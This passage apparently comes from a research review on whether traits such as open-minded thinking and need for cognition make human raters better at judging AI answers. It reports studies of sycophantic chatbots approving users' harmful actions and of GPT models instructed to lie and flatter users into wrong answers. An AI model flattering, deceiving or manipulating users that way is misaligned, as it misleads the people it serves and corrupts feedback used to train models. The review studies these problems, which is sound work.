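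The other reason is inattention. Hubeny and colleagues dropped everyone who failed an attention check, including 72 of the 301 people who finished the vaccine study. For their large American sample, Maertens and colleagues report dropping only people who did not finish or who fell outside the age and gender quotas. Someone who clicked at random would classify about 10 of the 20 headlines correctly, compared with an average of 14. They would also score near the middle of the AOT scale, below most people. A group of such people would create a correlation between AOT and accuracy even if the trait made no difference among attentive people. The number of random clickers is unknown, but developers can usually find careless raters with simpler checks than a questionnaire.

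The difficulty of the task also matters. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, gave 32 headlines about COVID-19 to 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students. Participants accepted about 91% of the true headlines and 9% of the false ones, for an average d′ of 2.83. The CRT correlated with d′ at only 0.18 and was unrelated to the acceptance threshold.

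When nearly everyone does well, differences between people are small and hard to measure. Scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines correlated at just 0.40 for d′. A developer might see the same pattern in a batch of easy comparisons, where neither trait could make much difference. The students were also fairly similar to one another, which tends to lower correlations. A pool of raters who have all passed the same entrance test would have the same problem.

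### Paid guesses and forecasts

People judging headlines mostly rely on what they already know, but a rater usually has to read a longer text and work out what it implies. Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of actively open-minded thinking on social media communication*, tested something closer to the rater's task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read 20 tweets by one author and guessed the author's gender, age, education or political party. They earned two cents per author, plus small bonuses, could judge as many authors as they liked, and had to wait at least ten seconds before answering. The researchers knew the correct answers, or had good evidence for them, and had measured the workers' AOT with nine items on a scale from 1 to 7.

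| What workers guessed | Workers | Average performance | Change for each extra point of AOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1,078 | 75.7% correct | odds × 1.064, or about 1 percentage point |
| Education (three levels) | 482 | 54% correct | odds × 1.141, or about 3 percentage points |
| Political party | 943 | 81.7% correct | odds × 1.240, or about 3 percentage points |
| Age | 691 | wrong by 7.25 years | 0.24 years closer |

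AOT predicted better guesses in all four tasks, but the effects are smaller than the paper's wording suggests. For gender, the odds of a correct guess were almost 50% higher for workers at the top of the AOT scale than for workers at the bottom, an increase that would take a worker from 71% correct to 78%. The paper instead describes the workers at the top as almost 50% more likely to be correct.

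This study resembles commercial rating in that the work was repetitive and paid by the piece, and thousands of judgments went into each estimate. It also shares the problem of inattention, since workers who rushed through the tweets may have rushed through the questionnaire too. AOT was the only trait in the analysis, so the results don't show whether a test of reading or reasoning would have predicted the same differences. The workers also judged people rather than arguments, and no author was trying to persuade them of a wrong answer.

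Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, suggest that AOT may improve judgment by leading people to look for more information. In three studies, they asked people to estimate or predict uncertain quantities and varied how much control people had over the information they could collect first. They compared AOT with NFC, grit (persistence towards long-term goals) and the tendency to search for the best option rather than a good enough one. They found that only AOT predicted performance. People high in AOT collected more information, and people who collected more made better estimates.

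This pattern does not prove that collecting information caused the better estimates, but such an effect is plausible in rating. A rater who can open a source or run code has much more chance to collect information than one who has three minutes to judge a long passage. Headline studies, in which people are supposed to answer from what they know, may therefore understate how much AOT would help raters who have time to check. They could also overstate how much it would help raters who don't, if open-minded people judge headlines well because they have read more news over the years.

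Forecasting tournaments test judgment over a longer period. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years. Carpenter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people high in AOT forecast more accurately. The events had clear outcomes, so scoring the forecasts did not depend on expert opinion. The forecasters were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the results may apply better to a specialist rating team than to the general public. But forecasters can return to a question as news arrives, whereas raters usually see each item once.

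### Need for cognition

There is less evidence on NFC, and it is less favourable. In Haran and colleagues' studies, the same people completed both questionnaires, and NFC did not predict performance. Someone can enjoy thinking hard without looking for evidence that might prove them wrong. Hubeny and colleagues measured a different trait with a similar name, need to evaluate, which is a tendency to form opinions about everything. People who scored higher on it had lower truth sensitivity for vaccine statements, though this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for attitudes to vaccines.

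Where NFC predicts accuracy, its overlap with cognitive ability may account for much of the link. NFC correlated with the CRT at 0.26 in Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues' study, and the CRT correlates with truth sensitivity at about 0.3. If NFC were related to truth sensitivity only through what the CRT measures, the expected correlation would be 0.26 × 0.3, or about 0.08. In that case, a developer who already had raters' CRT scores would learn nothing more about their truth sensitivity from their NFC scores.

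Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, compared ability and motivation. They gave people false information followed by a correction and studied how far their attitudes changed. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, was associated with the change, but need for cognition was not. Accepting a correction is a different task from spotting an error unaided, so this is only indirect evidence about raters. Ilis, Ilis and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, write more broadly that the link between need for cognition and susceptibility to misinformation is limited or inconsistent once general ability is taken into account, but they cite only Hutmacher and colleagues, so this isn't independent evidence.

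### Judging answers from language models

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the six-item NFC scale to 560 Americans who also judged the output of language models. For 54 questions on everyday subjects, the researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write correct answers, answers with a minor hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) and answers with a major hallucination. Each participant rated three answers of each kind for accuracy from 1 to 5. One group saw only the questions and answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third did their own searches.

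People higher in NFC gave lower accuracy ratings to answers with major hallucinations. They rated correct answers no lower than other people did, so they seem to have been better at spotting these errors rather than more suspicious of every answer. But the effect was equivalent to a correlation of only about −0.10, and it did not appear for minor hallucinations. The result for major hallucinations (p = 0.016) would only just remain significant after correcting for the three kinds of answer tested. The correlation is also close in size to the 0.08 we would expect from NFC's overlap with the CRT, and the analysis did not control for ability.

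Raters find minor errors harder to detect than major ones. Without search results, people rated correct answers 3.98 on average, answers with minor hallucinations 3.66, and answers with major hallucinations 3.01. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people need both motivation and the ability to detect errors when those errors are subtle. Dan has this difficulty with the loan question.

NFC was more closely related to confidence than to accuracy. People high in NFC were more confident in their ratings of all three kinds of answer (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14), including the kinds they rated no more accurately than anyone else. A developer who gave more weight to confident raters would therefore tend to favour people high in NFC without getting better judgments of subtle errors. Search results lowered the average rating of answers with major hallucinations by almost 0.4 points,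 whereas people one standard deviation above average in NFC rated these answers only about 0.1 points lower.

The study had 560 people and known errors, so it is reasonable evidence that NFC at best weakly predicts how well people judge single answers to short factual questions. It is less informative about long answers, where enjoying effort may matter more because there is more to read. Each person also gave only nine ratings, which is too few to measure individual accuracy well and would make a real link look weaker.

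A much smaller study, *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025), reports a far larger effect. The researchers gave ten people a 20-item test of rational thinking and grouped them by score. Each person then judged whether GPT-4's answers to 25 multiple-choice questions were correct, and later judged the same answers again. The high scorers repeated 92% of their judgments and disagreed with the answer key on 8% of the items, compared with 45% and 34% for the low scorers. The researchers conclude that developers should test raters' rationality in advance and give more weight to reliable raters.

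The study cannot support that advice. With ten people, one or two unusual raters could produce most of the difference. A single doctoral student wrote the answer key, so any mistakes in it would count against raters who were right. The method section also divides people by test score, but the results section refers to "legal experts" and the "general population". If the groups did differ in profession, professional training could explain the gap as well as rationality could.

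The low scorers repeated only 45% of their judgments, which is no better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between "correct" and "incorrect". This is strange because they disagreed with the key on only 34% of the items, and guessing would have led them to disagree on about half. They may have lost interest in the second round, or the numbers may be too small to mean much.

Even if the result held up in a larger sample, it would not be evidence for a general trait. Alsagheer and colleagues sorted raters by their answers to the same kind of questions that the raters then judged answers to. Someone who can solve a reasoning problem can usually tell whether GPT-4 has solved it. The sorting test is therefore more like a work-sample test, which consists of tasks from the job itself, than a questionnaire about how people prefer to think.

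Neither study measured AOT, so the evidence that AOT predicts accurate rating still comes from studies of headlines, tweets and forecasts. A developer could test this directly by giving the 13-item questionnaire to raters who already judge gold items, which are rating tasks with known correct answers. If the true correlation between AOT and accuracy were 0.3, a study of about 320 raters would estimate it to within roughly 0.1, while a study of ten could easily produce anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

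## Whether open-minded raters resist agreement and flattery

Most of the evidence is against the claim that people who score high in actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are less partial to their own views. This weakens the case for choosing open-minded raters to make a model less sycophantic. That case also assumes that raters prefer answers that agree with them, which has good support, and that training on those preferences makes a model more sycophantic, which is plausible.

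### The preference for agreement

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful (cited in Naveed and Fain, 2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*). Later experiments asked people to rate such answers directly.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read an answer that either took the asker's side or agreed with the forum. In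 the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

People rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who talked to the sycophantic chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. People who had talked to that chatbot also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

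The experiments don't show whether open-minded people have a weaker preference for agreement, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure AOT or need for cognition (NFC). An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers two of the experiments and lists what they did measure: age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, knowledge and use of AI models, and the Big Five personality traits. None of these significantly changed how much people preferred the sycophantic answers. Openness to experience is the closest of these to AOT, but the ten-item personality questionnaire has only two items on it.

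In one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, the answers had a larger effect on people's sense of being right among those with positive attitudes to AI. In the other, the effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective. The result for attitudes to AI did not replicate in the live chats.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, but their experiments could have missed a trait that matters. In the first experiment, sycophancy raised the quality ratings of neutrally worded answers by 0.64 points. Each extra point of conscientiousness seemed to increase this effect by 0.29 points, but the increase was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. If each point of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) had reduced the effect by a third, or about 0.21 points, an experiment of this size would probably not have detected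 it.

The participants were also users, not raters. People who compare two answers to their own question are in a similar position, since an agreeable answer flatters them. A paid rater who reads a stranger's question has less at stake, because an answer that agrees with the stranger flatters the rater only if the rater shares the stranger's view or identifies with their situation.

Another limitation is that people saw an answer that either approved of their behaviour or condemned it, so they may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral option. They had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one that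 challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

The other 227 people chose the neutral or challenging assistant, so people differ in how much they want agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether AOT or NFC predicts the choice. In a separate three-week experiment, they found that agreeableness and earlier trust in AI advice did not detectably change the main effects of sycophancy.

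Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model that differed only in their system prompts (instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts). The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. The table compares three of the four versions on two standard tests.

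| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate when a user repeatedly challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people each got feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. People may therefore penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, but each version had only about 50 users per study, too few to detect small differences.

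### From preferences to sycophantic models

If raters share a preference for agreement, training should pass it on to the model, and adding more raters will not prevent this. Sycophancy is common in finished models. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. Among answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, the models approved about 87% of the time on average, and people 39%. These figures exclude most of the models' answers, which did not take a clear side.

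However, Cheng and colleagues did not test the same models before preference training, so the comparison does not show that raters caused the difference. They infer that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. When users described harmful or dishonest actions, the 11 models' approval rates ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model, again counting only answers that took a side. Developers' choices about data, instructions and training methods may explain much of that range.

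Such choices can have large effects. In Naveed and Fain's study, changing the system prompt raised accuracy under challenge by 22 percentage points with no change of raters. But users liked the more accurate version less, so a developer who trained it on their ratings could lose some of the improvement. Changing the raters would be worthwhile if some raters could be relied on not to penalise disagreement.

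### Open-mindedness and partiality

The third premise follows from Baron's definition of AOT, but Hubeny and colleagues found no reliable link between AOT and myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak describe more than two decades of similar results, many from their own research group. They call the pattern a paradox because AOT predicts good performance on most other reasoning tasks.

In some of these studies, people wrote arguments for and against a position on a public issue. They wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of that imbalance measures myside bias. The bias was substantial on several issues but did not correlate with AOT, NFC or dogmatism. Another study measured bias both in the arguments people wrote and in how they judged evidence. Neither measure correlated significantly with AOT or NFC.

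Judging arguments is closer to a rater's work than writing them is. In studies of how people judge arguments, participants rate the strength of arguments on both sides of an issue, and biased participants rate those for their own side higher. Stanovich and Toplak's group found that AOT had a negligible relation to this bias. A separate group, led by Stenhouse, also found no sign that AOT predicted it.

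Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives who score high in AOT disagree more about climate change than those who score low. They should disagree less if open-minded people follow the evidence more closely. A later study by Stenhouse's group did not reproduce the increase, but it did not find a reduction either. A gap in opinion is only indirect evidence of bias, because open-minded people on each side may have read more, from different sources. The studies of arguments avoid this problem because everyone judges the same material.

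These are mostly null results, and a small study can miss a modest effect. Two research groups using several methods are less likely to have both missed a strong one. Stanovich and Toplak call the finding "very troubling", and they have little reason to exaggerate the failure because they developed the AOT scale themselves.

### Possible reasons for the paradox

Stanovich and Toplak's main explanation is that myside bias involves convictions, beliefs that people hold with emotional commitment and treat as part of who they are. They contrast it with belief bias, in which ordinary knowledge interferes with reasoning. For example, many people accept the argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things" because its conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises. AOT does predict who avoids this mistake, but avoiding it takes much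 less detachment than setting aside one's political convictions.

They also distinguish beliefs that evidence can settle, such as that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, from beliefs that it can only influence, such as that Americans spend too much on health care. Beliefs of the second kind depend partly on values and are more likely to become convictions.

Another possibility is that people don't notice when myside bias is affecting them. In a typical reasoning problem, people can often sense that the tempting answer conflicts with another one, which gives an open-minded person a reason to stop and think. An argument for their own side may seem good without any sense of conflict.

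High scores may also come partly from the questionnaire's wording. When people are asked whether they should revise their opinions in response to evidence, they can choose which opinion to imagine. Someone who thinks of a preference for Pepsi over Coke can agree easily, but might hesitate if the item named their vote in the last presidential election.

Myside bias may not be a stable trait, which is the most serious difficulty for choosing raters. According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who show a lot of bias on one issue do not tend to show a lot on another, but some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. If so, no general questionnaire could identify impartial raters, and a developer would have to measure bias separately for each topic.

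Stanovich and Toplak add that favouring one's own side is sometimes reasonable. Someone whose beliefs are mostly well founded has good grounds to doubt a new argument against them. A doctor who gives a low rating to an answer claiming that vaccines cause autism is using relevant knowledge. A developer would not want to exclude that doctor for failing to treat both sides equally.

### What open-minded raters could still improve

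Baron's account of AOT suggests that if people fall short of their own standards of thinking mainly when they are strongly committed to a view, AOT can still help when they are not. Stanovich and Toplak accept that their own explanation leads to much the same conclusion, but point out that this makes AOT less useful in politics and social policy, where impartiality is especially needed.

This defence works better for some kinds of sycophancy than for others. Suppose the user who asked about the loan adds that five years must be cheaper. An answer that agrees is sycophantic and wrong, but few raters have strong feelings about loan lengths, so AOT might well help a rater who shares the user's mistaken first impression to reconsider it. Cheng and colleagues contrast this kind of agreement with social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions or self-image. Suppose a user asks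 whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother, and the rater has done the same. The rater may well have a conviction about this, and there is little reason to expect AOT to help.

Open-minded raters might also judge quality better without being less partial. Stanovich and Toplak report that in their early studies, AOT predicted how well people evaluated arguments, even after accounting for cognitive ability. In the formula for raters' choices, such raters would have a higher precision, β, but would give the same bonus to answers that agree with them. Suppose all raters give the agreeable answer a bonus of 1.5, as in the earlier example, and β is 2 for open-minded raters and 0.5 for the others. The table shows how often each group would choose the honest answer.

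| How much better the honest answer is | Open-minded raters, β = 2 | Other raters, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 73% | 56% |
| 1 point | 27% | 44% |

When the honest answer is much better, the open-minded raters choose it more consistently than the other raters, because its advantage outweighs the agreeable answer's bonus. When it is only slightly better, the bonus outweighs its advantage, and they choose the agreeable answer more consistently. In this example, training on their choices would discourage blatant flattery but encourage subtler flattery. The difference in β is much larger than the modest correlations between AOT and accuracy would justify, so any real effect would be smaller in both directions.

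### Measuring open-mindedness by behaviour

If questionnaires cannot identify impartial raters, developers could test how people behave instead. Stanovich and Toplak recommend presenting a person with evidence against a specific belief they hold and observing how they respond.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, developed a different test, which measures how well people can state the other side's case. They recruited 600 people in equal numbers from both sides of three British debates: veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side had written them. A reason written for the other side passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons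 their own side had written.

About 71% of the imitated reasons on veganism passed, compared with 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines. People did well partly because Brand and colleagues removed sarcastic and insulting remarks before anyone rated the reasons. One vaccine supporter, for example, had attributed the opposing view to "idiots".

People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents, but the size of the difference depended on the scoring rule. A stricter rule required real supporters to agree clearly with the imitated reason. Under that rule, 70% of those who passed on the topic of veganism rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. The rule favoured non-vegans, because vegans readily agreed with almost any argument for veganism. Under the rule that compared imitated reasons with real ones, the figures were 58% and 56%.

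Brand and colleagues did not give people the AOT questionnaire, so it is unknown whether people who score high on it would do better on the test. They doubt that open-mindedness is a lasting trait that applies to every subject, and suggest that it depends on a person's experience of each debate. The test measures knowledge of the other side's arguments, not fairness towards them, so a rater could write a convincing case for Brexit and still give higher marks to answers that oppose it.

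A more direct test would use the rating task itself. Naveed and Fain tested models for bias by giving them pairs of stories that describe the same conflict from opposite sides and checking whether a model told both people they were right. A developer could similarly ask raters to score pairs of answers that are equally well argued but reach opposite conclusions, and separately ask for the raters' own views. Raters who consistently gave higher scores to the side they agreed with would show the bias that matters for training. If bias varies by subject as much as Stanovich and Toplak believe, the results would apply only to the subjects in the test.

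### Open-mindedness after a flattering conversation

Sycophantic answers may also affect how open-minded people are. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 Korean adults discuss three moral dilemmas with a chatbot, such as whether to tell a friend about a fiancé's infidelity. For one dilemma, the chatbot praised the person's choice. For another, it avoided judgment and said the decision was up to them. For the third, it discussed the advantages and disadvantages of each option. The researchers varied which dilemma went with which style.

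After each conversation, people answered ten items from an AOT questionnaire, adapted to that discussion. On the items about avoiding dogmatism, they averaged 5.18 out of 7 after the balanced conversation, 4.29 after the non-committal one and 4.09 after the praise. They almost never changed their decisions, but their confidence rose by 9.0 points on a 100-point scale after the praise and by 4.7 after the balanced conversation.

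Ryu and colleagues did not measure AOT before the conversations, so the balanced chatbot may have raised people's scores rather than the sycophantic ones lowering them. That chatbot had just encouraged people to consider both sides, which may have prompted them to describe themselves as open-minded. A larger experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 people, suggests that any effect does not last. People who regularly talked to a sycophantic assistant ended with almost exactly the same intellectual humility, a trait close to AOT, as those who talked to a neutral one.

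A short-lived effect could still matter for raters, who may read agreeable answers for hours at a time. It could also distort their AOT scores, so developers who use these scores should collect them before raters start work.

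## Whether the traits predict who is persuaded by a wrong answer

A wrong answer is harder to reject when it comes with good-sounding reasons, such as the plausible evidence that Wen and colleagues' reading model invented. Need for cognition (NFC) has long been part of research on this problem, because the two psychologists who defined it also developed a well-known theory of persuasion.

### Two routes to persuasion

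In 1986, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to persuasion. People who are willing and able to think about a message's content, which Petty and Cacioppo call elaboration, judge it mainly by its arguments. This is the central route. Other people rely more on cues that are easy to notice, such as a confident tone or a list of credentials. This is the peripheral route. Most people use both to some degree.

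NFC affects how willing people are to think. According to the model, people high in NFC give more weight to arguments and less to surface cues. They are more likely to notice an argument's flaws and merits, so they should be less persuaded than other people by weak arguments and more persuaded by strong ones, rather than harder to persuade in general.

A well-argued falsehood is a hard case for the theory. The model defines a strong argument as one that people find convincing when they think about it, and some false arguments fit that definition. Suppose the wrong answer to the loan question, five years, includes the point that inflation makes later payments cheaper in real terms. That is true, but unless inflation is higher than the interest rate, the saving is too small to make up for the extra interest. A rater who skims the answer may ignore the point about inflation, while one who enjoys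 thinking may follow it and be convinced, or may think further and see why it fails.

In the formula for raters' choices, NFC could therefore reduce the bonus a wrong answer gets for sounding confident but increase the bonus it gets for its reasoning. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that chatbots can produce reasons and counterarguments for people who want to think, and fluent, confident language for people who don't. We can't tell from the theory alone whether NFC would help a rater who reads a wrong answer that offers both.

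### Discussing a question with an unreliable advisor

The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in which an advisor often argued for a wrong answer. The researchers wrote 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, is the jar half full on day 5 or day 9? The answer is day 9. The questions were difficult, and students in the first two experiments got only 49% of them right, about the same as guessing.

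Each person answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's original answer.

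In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They had been very unsure about the fifth question. Of the students whose advisor had been right on the first four questions, 95% adopted its answer to the fifth, and 61% of those whose advisor had been wrong on all four still did. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and between 88% and 90% of each group adopted the advisor's final answer regardless of its record. The advisor was not detectably more persuasive on the fifth question when it was right than when it was wrong in either experiment.

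The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the advisor. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues chose at random who received feedback. They also gave some students a single message stating which answer was correct (a bare hint) instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

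| Advisor's earlier record | Conversation, no feedback | Conversation, feedback | Hint, no feedback | Hint, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% | 19% | 25% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% | 16% | 6% |

Feedback reduced the share of students who accepted a bad advisor's final wrong answer from 48% to 21%, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the advisor had always been right before. Students seem to have learned how far to trust the advisor rather than how to recognise a wrong argument. A rater who finds that a model is nearly always right could therefore become worse at catching its rare mistakes.

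Conversations were also much more persuasive than hints. Most raters read a written explanation that they cannot question, so their situation falls somewhere between the two. Raters who compare answers also see a competing answer, which may expose weaknesses that these students had to find for themselves.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The people receiving advice were 263 American adults recruited online. GPT-5 won agreement in 83% of conversations and the human advisors in 65%. On the final question, the human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% of the time when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

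Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with language models and found that people resisted false arguments better than true ones only if they started out confident. According to their model, people who were 90% sure gave up a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong answer 77% of the time. At 50% confidence, the two rates were almost equal. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

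Surface cues may have contributed to the advisors' success. A language model labelled the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. AI advisors that flattered the person's intelligence in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of winning agreement, after adjusting for how the person opened the conversation. Appeals to authority, another surface cue, were associated with less success, but this link disappeared when the researchers analysed all the tactics together. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so flattery may not have caused the agreement.

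### How much need for cognition mattered

At the end of the first three experiments, students filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, with three items on each of ten traits, including NFC, self-control and sensation seeking. Students one standard deviation higher in NFC were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the advisor's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards it. Both estimates control for students' initial confidence and whether the advisor was right.

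NFC was the only one of the ten traits with a link that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Its link with the change in confidence was clearly significant (p = 0.009), but its link with adopted answers just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054).

Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first, but they gave in to the advisor about as often as the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully about an argument may help people resist more than expertise does. That conclusion may not apply to specialist raters, because very few of the students reported advanced training and the study did not test their knowledge independently.

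The NFC link is small compared with the effect of feedback. Feedback reduced acceptance of the consistently wrong advisor's answer by 27 points, about seven times the difference associated with one standard deviation of NFC. With samples of this size, the true effect of feedback could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 45 points, and the true difference for NFC from about 1 to 7.

It is also unclear whether students high in NFC resisted falsehoods or resisted persuasion in general. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the advisor was right, but they do not report separate NFC results for true and false claims. Suppose a rater starts with the right answer to 50 of 100 questions, and an advisor argues against every answer. If the rater were 4 percentage points harder to persuade, on right and wrong answers alike, they would keep two more of each and end up no more accurate. They would have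 a stricter acceptance threshold but no greater truth sensitivity.

The questionnaire raises two further doubts. First, all three NFC items express a dislike of thinking, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much". Students who tend to agree with any statement would therefore get low NFC scores, and they might also agree more readily with an advisor. This could link low NFC to persuasion even if enjoying thought made no difference. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agreeing with most of the other items also counted as a sign of susceptibility, yet the other traits had weaker links with persuasion. Second, the students answered these items after the conversations. Some had just learned that the advisor had talked them out of a right answer, which may have affected how they described themselves.

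### The opposite result in Talk2AI

In the Talk2AI project, Carrillo and colleagues found that people higher in NFC reported more opinion change. The 770 participants, all Italian adults, each had four weekly conversations with one of four chatbots on a single topic, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views. More agreeable and more extraverted people also reported more change, but trust in language models was the strongest predictor.

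The best predictive model, which used personal traits and features of the conversations, explained only about a third of the variation in reported opinion change. There was no sharp division between people a chatbot could persuade and people it could not. The paper's title is therefore too strong in saying that language models can persuade "only" psychologically susceptible people.

The most likely reason for the conflict with Jones and colleagues is that the two studies measured different outcomes. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people how influenced they felt. Someone who enjoys thinking might report more change because the conversation gave them new points to consider, even if their position stayed the same. Participants' conviction in their original arguments changed little from week to week. Carrillo and colleagues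 interpret the opinion-change ratings as a sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of lasting change.

The topics differed too. Talk2AI covered broad topics like climate change and anxiety about mathematics, which have no single correct conclusion, and its chatbots were not told to defend a false answer. If the chatbots gave good reasons, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people high in NFC would change their views more. In that case both results could be right, but Talk2AI would be poor evidence about how well people resist falsehoods.

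The method might also have contributed. In the first three rounds of each conversation, participants could choose ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have led people low in NFC to question the chatbot more than they usually would. That could narrow the gap between them and people high in NFC, but it would not easily reverse it.

The wording of the scales is a more plausible cause of a reversal. A habit of agreeing with statements would raise scores slightly on the six-item NFC scale that Talk2AI used but lower them on the three negatively worded items that Jones and colleagues used. If that habit also made people accept an advisor's answer or report that a chatbot had influenced them, it would push the two results in opposite directions.

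The result from Jones and colleagues deserves more weight in choosing raters, because their questions had correct answers and they observed what people did. Talk2AI is still a reason not to assume that people who enjoy thinking are hard to persuade.

### Consulting an AI that gives wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, using seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

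People who worked alone solved 46% of the problems. Those with access to the AI solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also about 12 points more confident in their work than people without access, even though around half of the AI's answers were wrong.

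The table shows how three traits related to these choices. Each figure is the factor that multiplies the odds for someone one standard deviation higher on the trait.

| Trait | Consulting the AI | Solving the problem when the AI was wrong | Following the AI after consulting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
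| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |

The intelligence and trust figures in the last column are for wrong answers, but the NFC figure may cover all of the AI's answers. For someone who would otherwise follow wrong advice 80% of the time, an extra standard deviation of trust would raise this to 93%, and an extra standard deviation of fluid intelligence would lower it to 48%. If the NFC figure applies to wrong advice, an extra standard deviation of NFC would lower it to an estimated 75%, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%.

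People high in NFC solved more of the problems on which the AI was wrong, probably in part because they consulted it less. Raters can't do the same, because the model's answer is already on the screen unless the interface makes them think first. The last column is therefore closest to a rater's situation, and it shows no detectable link with NFC. However, it could understate how well people high in NFC resist wrong answers. They may have consulted the AI mainly about problems they found too difficult, on which they would also struggle to spot a wrong answer.

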